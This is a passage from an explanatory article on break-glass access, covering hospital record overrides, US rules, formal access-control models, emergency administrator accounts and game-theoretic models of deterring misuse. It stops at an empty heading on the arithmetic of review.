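# Break-glass access: letting staff override restrictions under logging and later review

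## What break-glass access is and why it is disputed

Break-glass access lets people override a computer system's refusal, on condition that the system records the override and someone reviews it afterwards. The name comes from the glass pane over a fire alarm or extinguisher, which anyone can break, though not without being noticed. Hospitals use such overrides for patient records and drug cabinets, and the engineers who run large computer services use them to reach production systems, the live machines that customers depend on. Developers of AI models face a similar problem, because a model's safeguards block some people who have good reasons for asking. People disagree about whether an approved way round a rule keeps staff from finding their own or becomes the way everyone works.

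### A refusal, an override and a log entry

An unconscious man may arrive at a hospital that has never treated him. His cancer records belong to another hospital, and he cannot give permission to open them. *Emergency Access in NCIS* (2019), a guide from Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) to its cancer record system, shows what happens when a doctor looks for another hospital's patient. An ordinary search returns "No Patient Found", although the record exists. If she has a clinical reason to go further, she can click a button marked Emergency Access. A warning appears that the system documents such searches. When she clicks OK, the search runs across the whole system, and the record opens on a background of a different colour, a sign that she is working outside the ordinary rules. She can move around only in that patient's record at the other hospital, and the one navigation button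 takes her back to her own hospital. Administrators can later open a list of every use of the function.

The failed search is an example of default deny, a rule under which the system refuses every access unless a policy expressly allows it. Such policies often take the form of role-based access control (RBAC), which assigns permissions to roles, such as nurse or doctor, and roles to people. According to *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, RBAC saves administrators from assigning privileges to each of a large number of individuals. The Irish system also requires a link between the patient and the doctor's own hospital, which the unconscious man doesn't have. The doctor's click is an override, meaning one use of a break-glass mechanism. Later review examines whether the override was justified, with consequences if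 it was not.

The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that care is often unpredictable and hard to map to strict access rules, so clinicians will sometimes need to override even well-written rules. Administrators could widen roles until nobody is refused access, but NIST warns that role-based access control (RBAC) raises privacy and security risks when a role gives its holders more information than they need. An override lets a hospital keep roles narrow and still treat patients whose needs the rules don't cover.

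An override has to leave a record that a reviewer can use. *Break-Glass on FHIR solution* (2015), a blog post about a standard for exchanging health records, lists what that record should contain: who declared the override, when and where, the policy that permitted it, and an explanation typed by the user. The record is supposed to trigger an investigation by the privacy and security office together with the clinical safety office. A Swiss hospital doctor interviewed for the study *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?* describes much the same routine. To open another department's file, she has to "break the glass" and give a reason she could defend, such as an emergency or a request for her expert opinion.

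A doctor who sees "No Patient Found" on the Irish screen can't tell whether the record is hidden or doesn't exist without pressing Emergency Access. *Break-Glass on FHIR solution* warns against this design, arguing that if users get no notice that the system is withholding something, either the ordinary rules apply and the override goes unused, or "it is always an emergency". Some overrides will therefore result from the wording of a message and have little to do with emergencies or curiosity.

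### Two problems under one name

The term had a narrower meaning in its early medical use. The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from American, European and Japanese manufacturers' associations, dealt with operators who cannot log in because normal authentication fails or is not working properly, such as a radiographer whose scanner will not accept her password. It covered both information systems and the devices that acquire medical data.

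The Irish doctor has logged in and the system has established who she is, but it still denies her access to this record. Security engineers call proving a person's identity authentication and deciding what that person may do authorisation. "Break-glass" now covers failures of both. Operations teams often use the term for an emergency account, a highly privileged login for times when "standard administrative access paths are unavailable", as the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* puts it.

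The difference matters most for later review. The log records the name of a doctor who overrides a refusal after logging in. If several people share an emergency login, it records only the account, so someone has to keep a separate record of who was using it. Nearly all the evidence on patient records is about overriding a refusal, and it applies only partly to emergency accounts.

*healthcare fail open vs fail closed* (2013), a post on the same blog, treats both problems as cases of one choice. A bank whose access controls break down fails closed, telling customers to come back tomorrow, while an emergency exit fails open. The post argues that healthcare should also fail closed by default, and far more often than people in the field suppose. It should fail open only when refusing access would do more damage to the patient or the provider than the breach of privacy would. The examples are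 a disaster that puts a whole hospital into emergency mode, a doctor's written judgement that treatment requires the record, and a broken fingerprint reader that leaves a user with a weaker proof of identity. In each case, somebody must check the log afterwards, and the organisation should punish anyone who lacked an overwhelming justification.

Just-in-time access resembles break-glass access, but users usually need someone's approval before they receive a permission, which then expires automatically. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) proposes handling even emergencies this way. Emergency accounts would hold no permissions of their own and could only request them, several people would have to approve each request, and the security team would get an immediate alert. The paper calls this a better break-glass strategy, though it moves the main check from after the act to before it. That prevents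 a good deal of misuse, but it also makes staff wait for approval in an emergency, which is the delay an override exists to avoid.

Break-glass access is also close to unsanctioned circumvention, which means getting around a restriction in a way the organisation has not approved. The usual example is using a borrowed password. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use*, a study of patients who give relatives access to their online health records, notes that people often share passwords with friends, relatives and coworkers, and mentions break-glass as a more private way to share health information. In a hospital, a borrowed password and an override can open the same chart for the same purpose. Only the override records who opened the chart and why, because access with a borrowed password is logged as ordinary work by the password's owner.

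### What American rules require

The Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, allows system access only to people and programs that hold access rights, which is default deny (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*). Section 164.312(a)(2)(ii) requires organisations to establish procedures "for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency", and a separate standard requires them to record and examine activity in their systems. This wording does not require hospitals to give staff an override button. The government's explanation of the rule, quoted in federal certification guidance, gives the example of a disaster that knocks out electrical power, which is closer to the white paper's example of a failed login than to a doctor being refused access.

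To be certified, record software must also let "an identified set of users" reach health information during an emergency, according to *Emergency access* (2025), from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC leaves the definition of an emergency to the law, each organisation's policies and the standard of care, and adds that the term can include normal patient care when timely access becomes critical. Hospitals need that latitude because a doctor cannot always tell in advance which consultation will turn urgent, but it also means that staff can override refusals every day without the hospital breaking the rules.

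The closest thing to an official definition of break-glass access is a control in NIST's catalogue, AC-3(10), which provides for an "audited override of automated access control mechanisms". Each organisation defines when the override applies and which roles may use it. The accompanying discussion limits use to the circumstances the organisation has defined, and mentions threats to human life and events that threaten the organisation's critical work. The control is optional, and CSF Tools' *AC-3*, a reference page on the catalogue, shows that NIST's standard baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems include the basic access control AC-3 without this enhancement.

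Some hospitals go well beyond what the law requires by putting a break-glass prompt on the record of every employee and every employee's immediate family. Many employees are also patients at the hospital, and the prompt is meant to protect their privacy from curious colleagues. UT Southwestern's *Epic security feature, Break The Glass, provides patient privacy protections for employees* announced that the Texas medical centre was expanding the feature for this purpose. AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, a 2025 entry in the American Medical Association's series on regulatory myths, states that HIPAA does not require the prompt. The law calls for reasonable steps to limit access to those who need it but does not specify which steps, though state rules and federal rules on some sensitive records may add requirements. Staff who meet the prompt must provide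 additional authentication and a specific business reason, and designated staff monitor each access. The AMA argues that using the prompt on every employee's chart takes time that clinicians owe to patients, and that hospitals should reserve it for employees who ask for it.

The AMA's complaint is about clicks, but prompts during ordinary work can also make the log less useful. If a doctor gets the prompt whenever she treats a nurse from her own hospital, her routine entries are mixed in with the ones worth investigating.

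These requirements seem settled for now. The final rule of November 2026 amends HIPAA's Privacy Rule but not its Security Rule, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026). Amendments to the Security Rule have been pending since January 2025, and final action is now projected for July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The proposal would make every specification in the Security Rule mandatory, but the emergency access procedure is already mandatory.

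### Two predictions

People who favour overrides reason that staff who are refused access during urgent work will get the job done somehow, and that a quick approved route will draw them away from borrowed passwords and screens that colleagues have left open. They also expect people without a good reason to stop at the warning. *FROM LEGISLATION TO PRACTICE*, a case study of a hospital that put break-glass prompts on genetic reports, offers some support for this second claim. Its user logs suggested that the prompt kept more unauthorised people out of the reports, and the researchers expected that in time only those with a real need would override it. But a log of the prompt cannot show what people did after they turned back. Some will have given up, and others may have asked a colleague with access to open the report for them.

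The opposing prediction is normalisation, in which overrides meant for exceptions become routine. If the override takes ten seconds and nothing bad follows, staff will use it whenever the rules obstruct their work. The log then grows faster than reviewers can check it, and the threat of review stops deterring misuse. Early evidence supports at least the start of this sequence. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on exceptions, and found the overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

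Four measurements would help to tell the predictions apart, and each is easy to misread.

- **The override rate.** This is the number of overrides divided by the number of times staff open a record. The share of staff who use overrides matters too: a thousand overrides a year could be one each by a thousand people or a hundred each by ten. A high rate shows that overrides are routine without showing why. The staff may be careless, or the roles may be too narrow for the work.

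- **The share justified.** Reviewers can work this out only for the cases they examine. If they pick the suspicious ones, the result will look worse than the truth, so an honest estimate needs a random sample. It also needs a standard of justification stricter than a filled-in reason box.

- **The share reviewed.** A privacy office that can examine 50 cases a week will get through all of them if staff make 50 overrides, and one in 40 if they make 2,000. A user's chance of being caught is this share multiplied by the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad override on sight. The second factor may be small when the only evidence is a typed phrase such as "patient care".

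- **Circumvention before and after the override is introduced.** This is the measurement that bears most directly on the first prediction, and it is the hardest to get, because a borrowed password looks normal in the log. Researchers would have to ask staff or watch them work, and they would have to start before the override went live. A comparison ward without the override would help, since hospitals tend to bring in new software together with new training and new warnings about privacy.

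The relief theory gains support if staff circumvent restrictions less often while overrides stay rare and mostly justified. It loses support if overrides rise, the share reviewed collapses and staff keep sharing passwords as before. A third outcome seems at least as likely as either, in which staff stop sharing passwords because they use the override for all the same access. Both camps could then claim to be right. At least as many people would look at patients' records, but the hospital's log would identify them correctly. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on whether anyone reads the log.

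## How overrides are built in hospitals and operations teams

Reviewers can judge an override only from what the software recorded, so the software's designers have to decide who may override which refusals, how much access an override grants and when that access ends. Hospitals usually build overrides into their access rules, while operations teams more often keep an emergency account locked away.

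### A third answer between yes and no

Under ordinary role-based access control (RBAC), an application sends the access-control engine the user's session, an operation such as reading, and an object such as a record. The engine returns either GRANT or DENY. A nurse who might have a good reason to read the record gets the same DENY as a passer-by, so a programmer who wants to offer her an override has to build it outside the engine. Brucker and Petritsch, of the research arm of the software company SAP, objected to this practice in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (2009). They argued that ad hoc additions make it hard to analyse in advance what a security policy allows.

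Ferreira's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (2010), adds "permission to break the glass" to the two usual answers to an access request, permit and deny. The system gives this third answer when a user is not authorised to read a record but is allowed to override the refusal. The application can then ask the user whether she wants to go ahead and, if the hospital wishes, require her to give a reason. Ferreira named the model BTG-RBAC, where BTG stands for "break the glass".

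The engine has to remember whether someone has broken the glass, so it keeps a state variable that starts as FALSE and becomes TRUE after an override. An administrator can give a role permission to read a record outright, or only while the variable is TRUE. Breaking the glass is an operation in its own right, which the administrator assigns to roles just as she assigns reading or writing. When a request arrives, the engine works through the possibilities as follows:

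- It returns GRANT if the user's role has the permission outright, or has it on condition that the glass is broken and the glass is in fact broken.
- Failing that, it returns permission to break the glass if the role may do so for that operation on that object.
- Otherwise it returns DENY.

Each answer can carry obligations, which are actions the system must carry out, such as notifying a manager. Ferreira writes the whole function like this:

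CheckBTGAccess: SESSIONS × OPS × OBS → {T, F, P_BTG} × 2^OBLGS

The left-hand side lists the session, the operation and the object. The right-hand side pairs one of the three answers (T for GRANT, F for DENY, P_BTG for permission to break the glass) with a set of obligations, which may be empty. 2^OBLGS stands for every possible set of the available obligations. A refusal can have obligations too, so a hospital could have the system alert someone whenever a person with no conceivable need tries to open a sensitive record.

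### One genetic report, three members of staff

Ferreira mentions a case in which a doctor may read genetic information and a nurse may not, but the nurse can break the glass in an emergency and justify it later. The example below adds a clerk, who has no reason to read the report, and a privacy officer, who can close it again. The rows follow the pattern of one of Ferreira's sample policies, with job titles instead of her abstract roles.

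| Role | Operation | Condition | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Read the report | None | None |
| Nurse | Read the report | Glass broken | None |
| Nurse | Break the glass for reading | None | Notify the manager; write to the audit log; reset after 30 minutes |
| Privacy officer | Reset the glass | None | None |

The clerk has no row, and under default deny that is enough to keep him out. A morning's requests would go like this:

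| Time | Request | State of the glass | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Doctor asks to read | Intact | GRANT |
| 09:05 | Clerk asks to read | Intact | DENY |
| 09:10 | Nurse asks to read | Intact | Permission to break the glass |
| 09:11 | Nurse breaks the glass | Intact, then broken | GRANT, with three obligations |
| 09:12 | Nurse asks to read again | Broken | GRANT |
| 09:20 | Clerk asks to read | Broken | DENY |
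| 09:42 | Nurse asks to read | Intact again | Permission to break the glass |

The nurse's override takes three calls to the engine. The first returns notice that an override is available. If she declines, the process ends. If she accepts, the application makes a second call to break the glass, and the engine checks that her role permits this, sets the variable to TRUE and returns the obligations. The application carries out the obligations and offers her the report again. The third call repeats her original request, which now succeeds because the variable is TRUE.

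Ferreira's sequence has a weak point between the second call and the third. The engine has already broken the glass, but it depends on the application to send the notification and write the log entry, and the sequence has no step for a failed notification. A hospital could have the application keep the report closed until it has carried out every obligation, but then a broken mail server would block a nurse in an emergency. It would make more sense to require only the log entry before opening the report, since the system can write it locally, and to let the email go out late.

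### Who else the override lets in

If a second nurse asks for the report at 09:20, she gets it without a prompt, because the state variable belongs to the role of nurse and not to the person who broke the glass. Ferreira defines the variable over role, operation, object and environment (such as a time period). She does not include the individual user, but her list of possible dimensions is open-ended, so a designer could presumably add it.

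In the policy above, only breaking the glass triggers an entry in the audit log, so a later reviewer will see the first nurse's name and her reason but nothing about the second nurse, who read the same report eight minutes later. The hospital can fix this by attaching the obligation "write to the audit log" to reading as well. Ferreira does this for one role in her sample policy but not for another.

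An administrator can also make the variable much broader. In one of Ferreira's examples, it covers every role and every operation on a record, with a new variable for each day. The hospital might use this setting for the genetic report and let a pharmacist read the report and a laboratory technician amend it, but only while the glass is broken. Neither may break the glass. When the nurse breaks it at 09:11 to read the report, she also lets the pharmacist read and the technician amend until midnight, without either of them seeing a prompt or giving a reason. The clerk still gets DENY, because a broad variable only satisfies the condition on permissions the administrator has already written and doesn't create new ones.

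Ferreira wanted one person to be able to open a resource for others, as happens when someone breaks the glass on a hotel fire door. The first, simpler version of her model didn't allow this because it tied each break-glass variable to a single combination of role, operation and object, and she counted that as a limitation. Shared access makes sense in a resuscitation, where six people may need the same chart and nobody wants six warning screens. But the reviewer then has one typed reason for six readers, and it explains only why the first of them opened the chart. A variable that covers only writing is a safer way to broaden access, since breaking the glass to write has no effect on people who may only read.

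The daily setting also has odd effects around midnight. Each day has its own variable, so a nurse who breaks the glass at 23:50 has ten minutes before the system prompts her again, while a colleague who does it at 00:05 has access to the record for almost 24 hours.

### Closing it again

In Ferreira's simple model, nothing set the variable back to FALSE after someone broke the glass. Her full model has three ways to reset it, and she holds that a system needs all three.

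In an automatic reset, the engine changes the variable itself after an event the administrator has specified, such as the passing of 30 minutes or a certain number of accesses. Ferreira lets each supplier decide which events its engine will support. In a semi-automatic reset, a component outside the engine watches for similar events and then calls a standard function, resetBTGstate. The nurse's third obligation works this way, with a separate obligations service keeping time. In a manual reset, a person whose role allows it, like the privacy officer in the example, makes the change.

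If an override resets after three accesses and several nurses share one count, colleagues can use up the first nurse's allowance. A manual reset ensures that a person is involved, but a record opened on Friday evening may stay open until Monday. A time limit avoids that but adds prompts during long emergencies. A nurse who needs a report throughout a three-hour crisis will have to break the glass about six times if the limit is 30 minutes, but only once if it is a day. Two hospitals with these limits would log different numbers of overrides for the same behaviour, so anyone comparing their override rates needs to know how each system resets.

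Ferreira's prototype took three months to build in 2008. It protected confidential student records on a demonstration website, where professors could read them, lecturers could break the glass and everyone else was denied access. Each override sent an email to a manager. The main technical obstacle was that nearly all decision engines keep no information about a request after answering it, so the design added a layer around an existing engine, PERMIS, to track which restrictions had been overridden.

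So the model can be built without replacing the software that makes access decisions. Ferreira states that restraining staff also requires a responsible person to audit their reasons and to seek further justification or disciplinary measures when those reasons are poor. She expected staff who knew this to limit themselves to accesses they could justify. A formal model cannot establish whether they would, and she later ran a pilot in a Portuguese hospital.

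### Allowing first and repairing later

A decade earlier, Povey (1999) had proposed a more permissive approach in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*. He objected that security systems account for the risk of granting access but rarely for the risk of withholding it. He describes an employee who comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. She could fix the file herself, but only the system administrator is allowed to edit it, and she can't find him.

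Povey sorts actions into legitimate ones, which the rules expressly allow, dangerous ones, which they expressly forbid, and questionable ones in between, such as editing the printer file. Povey's "optimistic" system blocks only dangerous actions, whereas an ordinary system also blocks questionable ones. Employees can take questionable actions without an emergency or a special button. The system logs these actions, and an administrator decides afterwards whether they were reasonable.

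This would be reckless without a way to repair damage, so Povey designed the system to make changes reversible. Before a program may run under the optimistic rules, someone must certify that a second program can return any data the first one changes to a valid state. Users must log in, and an administrator decides which programs each of them may use. The system logs every action in enough detail to reconstruct and reverse it, and programs can add to the log but not rewrite it. Povey wrote a prototype called tudo for the Solaris operating system, which checked programs' requests to the system and kept the information needed to restore changed files.

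Povey thought that financial systems should stay strict because of the risk of fraud, but that the optimistic approach might suit work such as healthcare, which is collaborative and often urgent. That seems reasonable for changes to a record, because a hospital can restore yesterday's medication list if nobody has acted on today's. It works much less well for reading, because a nurse who has seen her neighbour's genetic test result cannot be made to forget it. The integrity model that Povey builds on is concerned with keeping data valid, not with keeping it secret. When an override discloses information, reviewers can later punish the reader or warn the patient, but they cannot undo the disclosure. That is a good reason for hospitals to show staff a prompt before they open the record and not rely wholly on the log.

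Operations teams can use Povey's idea more easily. Many of them automatically block new software from production until a colleague has reviewed it, but an engineer fixing an outage at night may have no colleague awake. In Ferreira's terms, the operation is deploying, the object is the production service, and the obligations might be an alert and a compulsory review the next morning. The override could expire after a single deployment. If the engineer was wrong, the team can usually restore the old version, but not any data that the new one deleted in the meantime.

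### Deciding whether there is an emergency

In Ferreira's model, a nurse who is allowed to break the glass can do so at any time, and the engine does not check whether her emergency is real. Several earlier and later designs are meant to take the circumstances into account when deciding whether to allow an override.

Brucker and Petritsch add a hierarchy of emergency policies to the regular policy, each of which permits everything the regular policy does and more. In their example, the regular rule lets only the owner of a medical record update or delete it, while an emergency permission lets every user read any record, so that anyone could check a patient's medication. A separate policy determines who may activate each emergency policy. When a request comes in, the system tries the active policies in order, starting with the regular one, and applies the first that allows the request, along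 with its obligations. This keeps the override as close to the normal rules as possible. If two emergency policies are equally close to the normal rules but carry different obligations, the result depends on how the programmer implemented the sorting.

Activating an emergency level for everyone suits a disaster better than an ordinary ward. After a train crash, a hospital could activate a high level and switch it off the next day. It would not want to loosen the rules across the building for one unconscious patient. The design also allows the hospital to leave a low level active all the time and ask users to confirm each override, but that is close to an ordinary override button.

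Software often can't tell whether an emergency exists. Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014) report in *Rumpole* that existing break-glass languages assumed there was no emergency if they had no evidence of one. If a bedside monitor lost its connection, the missing data would therefore be treated as a reason to deny the doctor's claim of an emergency. Rumpole is a policy language that distinguishes "there is no emergency" from "nobody knows whether there is one", and it also recognises conflicting evidence. Marinovic's 2011 doctoral thesis, also titled *Rumpole*, introduced the model and uses these gaps in the evidence to adjust the conditions of an override. The system might only make the usual log entry when there is good evidence of an emergency, but could impose stricter obligations or bring in another person when evidence is missing. The thesis also provides for a response when someone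 fails to meet an obligation, which Ferreira's model leaves to the auditor.

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a system in which patients set their own rules about who may see which records. The system requires physiological evidence before overriding those rules. It also limits what the override opens, whereas most break-glass buttons open the whole record.

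The doctor logs in and identifies the patient by a biometric such as a fingerprint. Medical devices send readings like heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The system compares the readings with fixed criteria for a list of emergencies, including cardiac arrest, stroke and hypoxia (too little oxygen), and works out which of them apply. Each emergency has links to certain labels on past episodes of care. If S_em is the set of emergencies that apply and E is the set of approved links, the labels that the doctor may see are

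L_em = { l : (s, l) is in E for some s in S_em }

An outside body, the Emergency Authorization Authority, then checks the request and signs a token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted labels and a time limit. The database releases only episodes with at least one of those labels, and the doctor receives them as a short clinical brief. The patient's consent settings do not affect which episodes are released, so an old or badly worded restriction cannot block emergency treatment.

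Muslim and Grégoire tested the disclosure limit on synthetic records. With 500 record elements, the brief for a trauma patient contained 110 of them, or 22%, and the brief for hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) contained 35, or 7%. With 1,000 elements, the shares across the six emergencies ranged from 4.5% to 14.6%. The filter therefore removes most of the record, but the test doesn't show whether it removes the right things, because no clinician compared the briefs with what a patient's treatment would have required. The claim that essential information survives depends on whoever drew up the links.

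The framework could harm a patient whose readings match none of the listed emergencies. S_em is then empty, so L_em is empty too and the doctor sees nothing. This would happen, for example, with a confused patient who has normal blood pressure and is about to receive a drug that reacts badly with his regular medicine. The doctor would also miss a stroke patient's drug allergy if it appeared only in an episode labelled as trauma, unless someone had linked stroke with trauma. The framework would need an ordinary, broader override as a fallback for such cases, and staff might well start using that one by habit.

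The framework also guarantees that clinicians can open records they wrote and that patients can open their own, whatever the consent settings. This guarantee may do more good in daily work, since a doctor following up her own notes never has to break the glass. That keeps at least one kind of routine access out of the override log.

### Emergency accounts in a safe

All of these designs need the login system and the access-control engine to be running, so an organisation also needs a fallback for when they are not. Brucker and Petritsch summarise the traditional approach in four steps: create emergency accounts in advance, distribute them so that staff can reach them in time, monitor their use, and clean up afterwards. The account details might be on a printed page, a smart card or some other token, sometimes kept in an actual glass cabinet. Brucker and Petritsch's own design makes such accounts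 unnecessary for overriding a refusal, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't log in.

Microsoft recommends that organisations keep at least two emergency accounts in Entra ID, its cloud service for managing logins. An organisation might need one if a mobile network failure prevents administrators from receiving their login codes, if the outside service that verifies their identity is down, or if the last person with full administrative rights has left. Each account permanently holds the role of Global Administrator, which has very broad powers.

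Much of Microsoft's advice is meant to keep the emergency accounts working when other logins fail. The accounts should exist only in the cloud and not depend on the organisation's own login servers. They should use a different authentication method from administrators' everyday accounts, and their credentials must not expire or be removed in an automatic clean-up of unused accounts. They should also be exempt from any policy that could block a login, such as a rule that only company laptops may connect. The credentials, for example physical security keys, should be kept in fireproof safes in separate places.

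In 2024 Microsoft still described splitting a password into two or three parts, written on separate pieces of paper and stored in separate safes. If no single employee could open all the safes, the organisation had a simple form of two-person control. The current instructions favour passkeys or certificates, which resist phishing far better than a password. But whoever takes a security key out of the safe has the complete credential. A team that wants two people present therefore has to ensure that neither can get into the safe alone, for instance by giving one the combination and the other the key to the room.

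Emergency accounts are easy to monitor because nobody should be using them. Microsoft explains how to set a highest-severity alert that goes off at any login and notifies other administrators by email or text. This is a much better signal than an alert on a busy ward, where most overrides are legitimate. But the alert relies on a query that runs at intervals, so an intruder has at least a little time before anyone is alerted. The query also lists each account individually, so an administrator who creates a third emergency account without adding it to the query will get no warning when someone uses it.

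After an alert, a review team decides whether the event was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then checks whether the person's actions fit the account's purpose. Microsoft mainly recommends not tying the account to any individual, so the team may also have to establish who opened the safe. As an alternative, Microsoft offers a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes people more accountable and lets them use the account from home, but increases the number of powerful credentials and the places they are kept.

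The organisation should hold a drill at least every 90 days and whenever the relevant staff change, because a fault in an account that nobody uses can go unnoticed until an emergency. Authorised staff log in and perform an administrative task, and the team confirms that the alert fires. They also check that nobody has attached a personal phone to the account, which could give that person a private way in, and they change the safe's combination when someone with access leaves.

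### Are standing accounts worth the risk?

An account with permanent, nearly unlimited powers and an exemption from the usual login policies is worth stealing. *The Data Enclave Advantage* objects to such accounts for this reason and calls the traditional argument for them "fundamentally flawed". Under its just-in-time alternative, a thief who obtained the credential could do nothing with it without also deceiving the people who approve each request.

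Two of the paper's three authors work at AlienGiraffe AI, and the third advises the company. In this white paper, they argue for a data-access architecture they designed, but they report no trial of its emergency procedure. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but their evidence deserves a close look.

The paper's main example is a break-in at Microsoft, which it attributes to an attacker's use of an account with "exactly this type of elevated access". Elsewhere it describes the account as an old test account, outside production, that had accumulated privileges over time. The break-in is a strong argument for clearing out forgotten accounts, but it has little bearing on an account whose credential is in a safe, whose every login sets off an alert and which staff test four times a year. The other incidents in the paper, such as publicly exposed databases and stolen customer passwords, also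 involve permissions that people had left in place in ordinary use.

One objection to the just-in-time proposal is that the approval process may itself be part of the emergency. Microsoft's just-in-time tool lets an organisation require administrators to activate their powers when they need them, instead of holding them all the time. Microsoft warns that if every administrator is set up this way, activation requires approval, and nobody has named any approvers, requests go to the currently active administrators. There are none, so nobody can approve a request and the organisation is locked out. Microsoft gives this as one reason for keeping emergency accounts permanently active. Engineers have also been locked out during real outages.

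A large pool of approvers helps with some of this. Suppose a request needs two approvals and each approver has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes. The request succeeds 81% of the time with only two approvers and about 99.95% of the time with five. The second figure holds only if approvers are unavailable for unrelated reasons, such as sleep or a flight. Five approvers are no better than two if their approvals all travel over the mobile network that has just failed, or if the approval software runs on the servers the engineer is trying to repair.

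The objection is therefore strongest against emergency accounts that people use regularly and weakest against those kept for when the approval system fails. Engineers who use an emergency account every week because it is quicker than asking for approval effectively have a standing privilege, and just-in-time access would serve them better. An organisation can use just-in-time access for powerful but foreseeable work and keep one or two sealed accounts for when that breaks down. It would have to defend the sealed accounts as likely targets and require an explanation for every login outside a drill.

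## Theories of why overrides relieve pressure or become routine

A nurse who is denied access can give up, borrow a colleague's login or, if the hospital allows it, override the restriction. One explanation, taken from economics, is that she weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each option. If so, an employer can prevent misuse of overrides with the right mix of audits, penalties and rewards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA, described how conscientious people can gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal. If the same happens to nurses, they may eventually use the override without weighing the decision at all.

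### Too much access and too little

Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, made the economic case for letting employees raise their own access and auditing them afterwards. They considered firms where thousands of employees use thousands of applications, so managers can easily grant someone too much access or too little. An over-entitled employee may misuse data that her job doesn't require, and the firm loses the work that an under-entitled employee would have done with data she needs but can't open.

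Firms seem to err mostly towards giving too much access. *A Longer Leash*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, where Johnson was a professor, cites a 2008 study of an investment bank in which between 50% and 90% of employees had more access than they needed. In *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier reports two of Johnson's observations that help explain such figures. One business group of 3,000 people made 1,000 role changes in three months, so any list of who needed what was soon out of date. Firms also almost never took access away, and Johnson could predict how long people had worked at a firm from how much access they had.

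The players in Zhao and Johnson's model are the firm and its employees. The firm wants profit, which employees raise by using information well and reduce by misusing it, while employees look after themselves. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. The firm gives each employee a base level of access.
2. An employee who wants controlled data "escalates", which means that she gives herself the extra access without waiting for approval.
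3. The firm later audits the escalations and penalises anyone who abused them.

Zhao and Johnson find that such a policy can control both over-entitlement and under-entitlement while keeping the firm flexible. The firm can set base access fairly low, because an employee who turns out to need more can get it at once. It can allow this because the prospect of a penalty makes abuse not worth the risk. The decision is also made by the employee, who usually knows what her work requires before any administrator does.

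This is a mathematical result, not a trial result, and its assumptions are easier to meet in a bank than in a hospital. Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013), in *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control*, object that the firm must put a value on the opportunities that escalation lets employees take. A bank can estimate the profit on a deal, but they note that a hospital may have no dollar figure for care it failed to give. The scheme also needs auditors who can recognise abuse.

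Zhao and Johnson themselves advise against escalation for a firm's most sensitive information. A hospital would probably put psychiatric notes and genetic reports in that category, yet those are among the records it is most likely to protect with a break-glass prompt.

### What it takes to deter misuse

Review deters an improper override when

p × S > B

where p is the chance that the hospital detects and punishes the override, S is how much the sanction would hurt the user, and B is what the user gains. Suppose a clerk would pay $100 to read his neighbour's record, and a formal reprimand would hurt him as much as losing $1,000. Review deters him if he thinks the chance of a reprimand is above 10%. If the hospital would dismiss him instead, and he values his job at $50,000, a chance of just over one in 500 is enough.

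A harsher sanction can therefore save money on review, but it also makes reviewers' mistakes more harmful. If they wrongly dismissed one nurse for every 200 proper overrides, each proper override would carry an expected cost of $250 for a nurse who also values her job at $50,000. That is more than the clerk's whole gain from snooping, and most of the benefit of the nurse's override goes to the patient, so she might reasonably leave the record closed. Schneier reports that Johnson wanted controls that would not make people too risk-averse, and gives the example of Intel, which issued "speeding tickets" to employees who broke the rules. A small penalty does less damage when reviewers get a case wrong, but they have to catch more of the guilty for it to deter anyone.

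*Towards a Game Theoretic Authorisation Model* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2010) adds the employer's side and a reward for honest work. An employee asks for access to do a job, the employer grants or refuses it, and the employee either does the job or misuses the access. In simplified notation, V is the job's value to the employer, and r is the fraction of V that the employee receives as a reward. L is the employer's loss from misuse, and a is the fraction of L that the employee gains. T is the trouble of preparing the misuse, F is the fine, and p is again the chance of having to pay it.

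| | Employee does not misuse access | Employee tries to misuse access |
|---|---|---|
| Employer grants access | Employer: V; employee: rV | Employer: pF − (1 − p)L; employee: (1 − p)aL − T − pF |
| Employer refuses access | Employer: 0; employee: 0 | Employer: 0; employee: −T |

A selfish employee who has access will do the job if rV is greater than (1 − p)aL − T − pF. With a misuse worth $100, a fine of $1,000, no preparation and no reward, p has to be above about 9%. A $50 reward for honest work lowers that threshold to about 4.5%, so the employer could run roughly half as many audits. Schneier mentions that Johnson's designs included rewards for compliance, and needing fewer audits is one reason to include them.

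The 9% is lower than the clerk's 10% because an employee who is fined in this game gains nothing from the misuse. That assumption fits someone caught before he can sell a stolen database, but not the clerk, who has read his neighbour's record whether or not anyone catches him. The simpler condition is therefore a better guide to snooping.

Salim and colleagues, like Povey, count the value lost when access is refused, which is V in their game. But a refused employee in the game can't borrow a password, whereas a real nurse can compare the override with other ways in. Breaking the glass may take her 20 seconds and bring a query from the privacy office next week, while using a colleague's unlocked screen takes two seconds and puts the colleague's name in the log. Any extra scrutiny of overrides makes the unlocked screen more attractive, unless the hospital also does something about unlocked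 screens. Even if p × S > B held for every override, the clerk could still snoop by another route.

### The arithmetic of review

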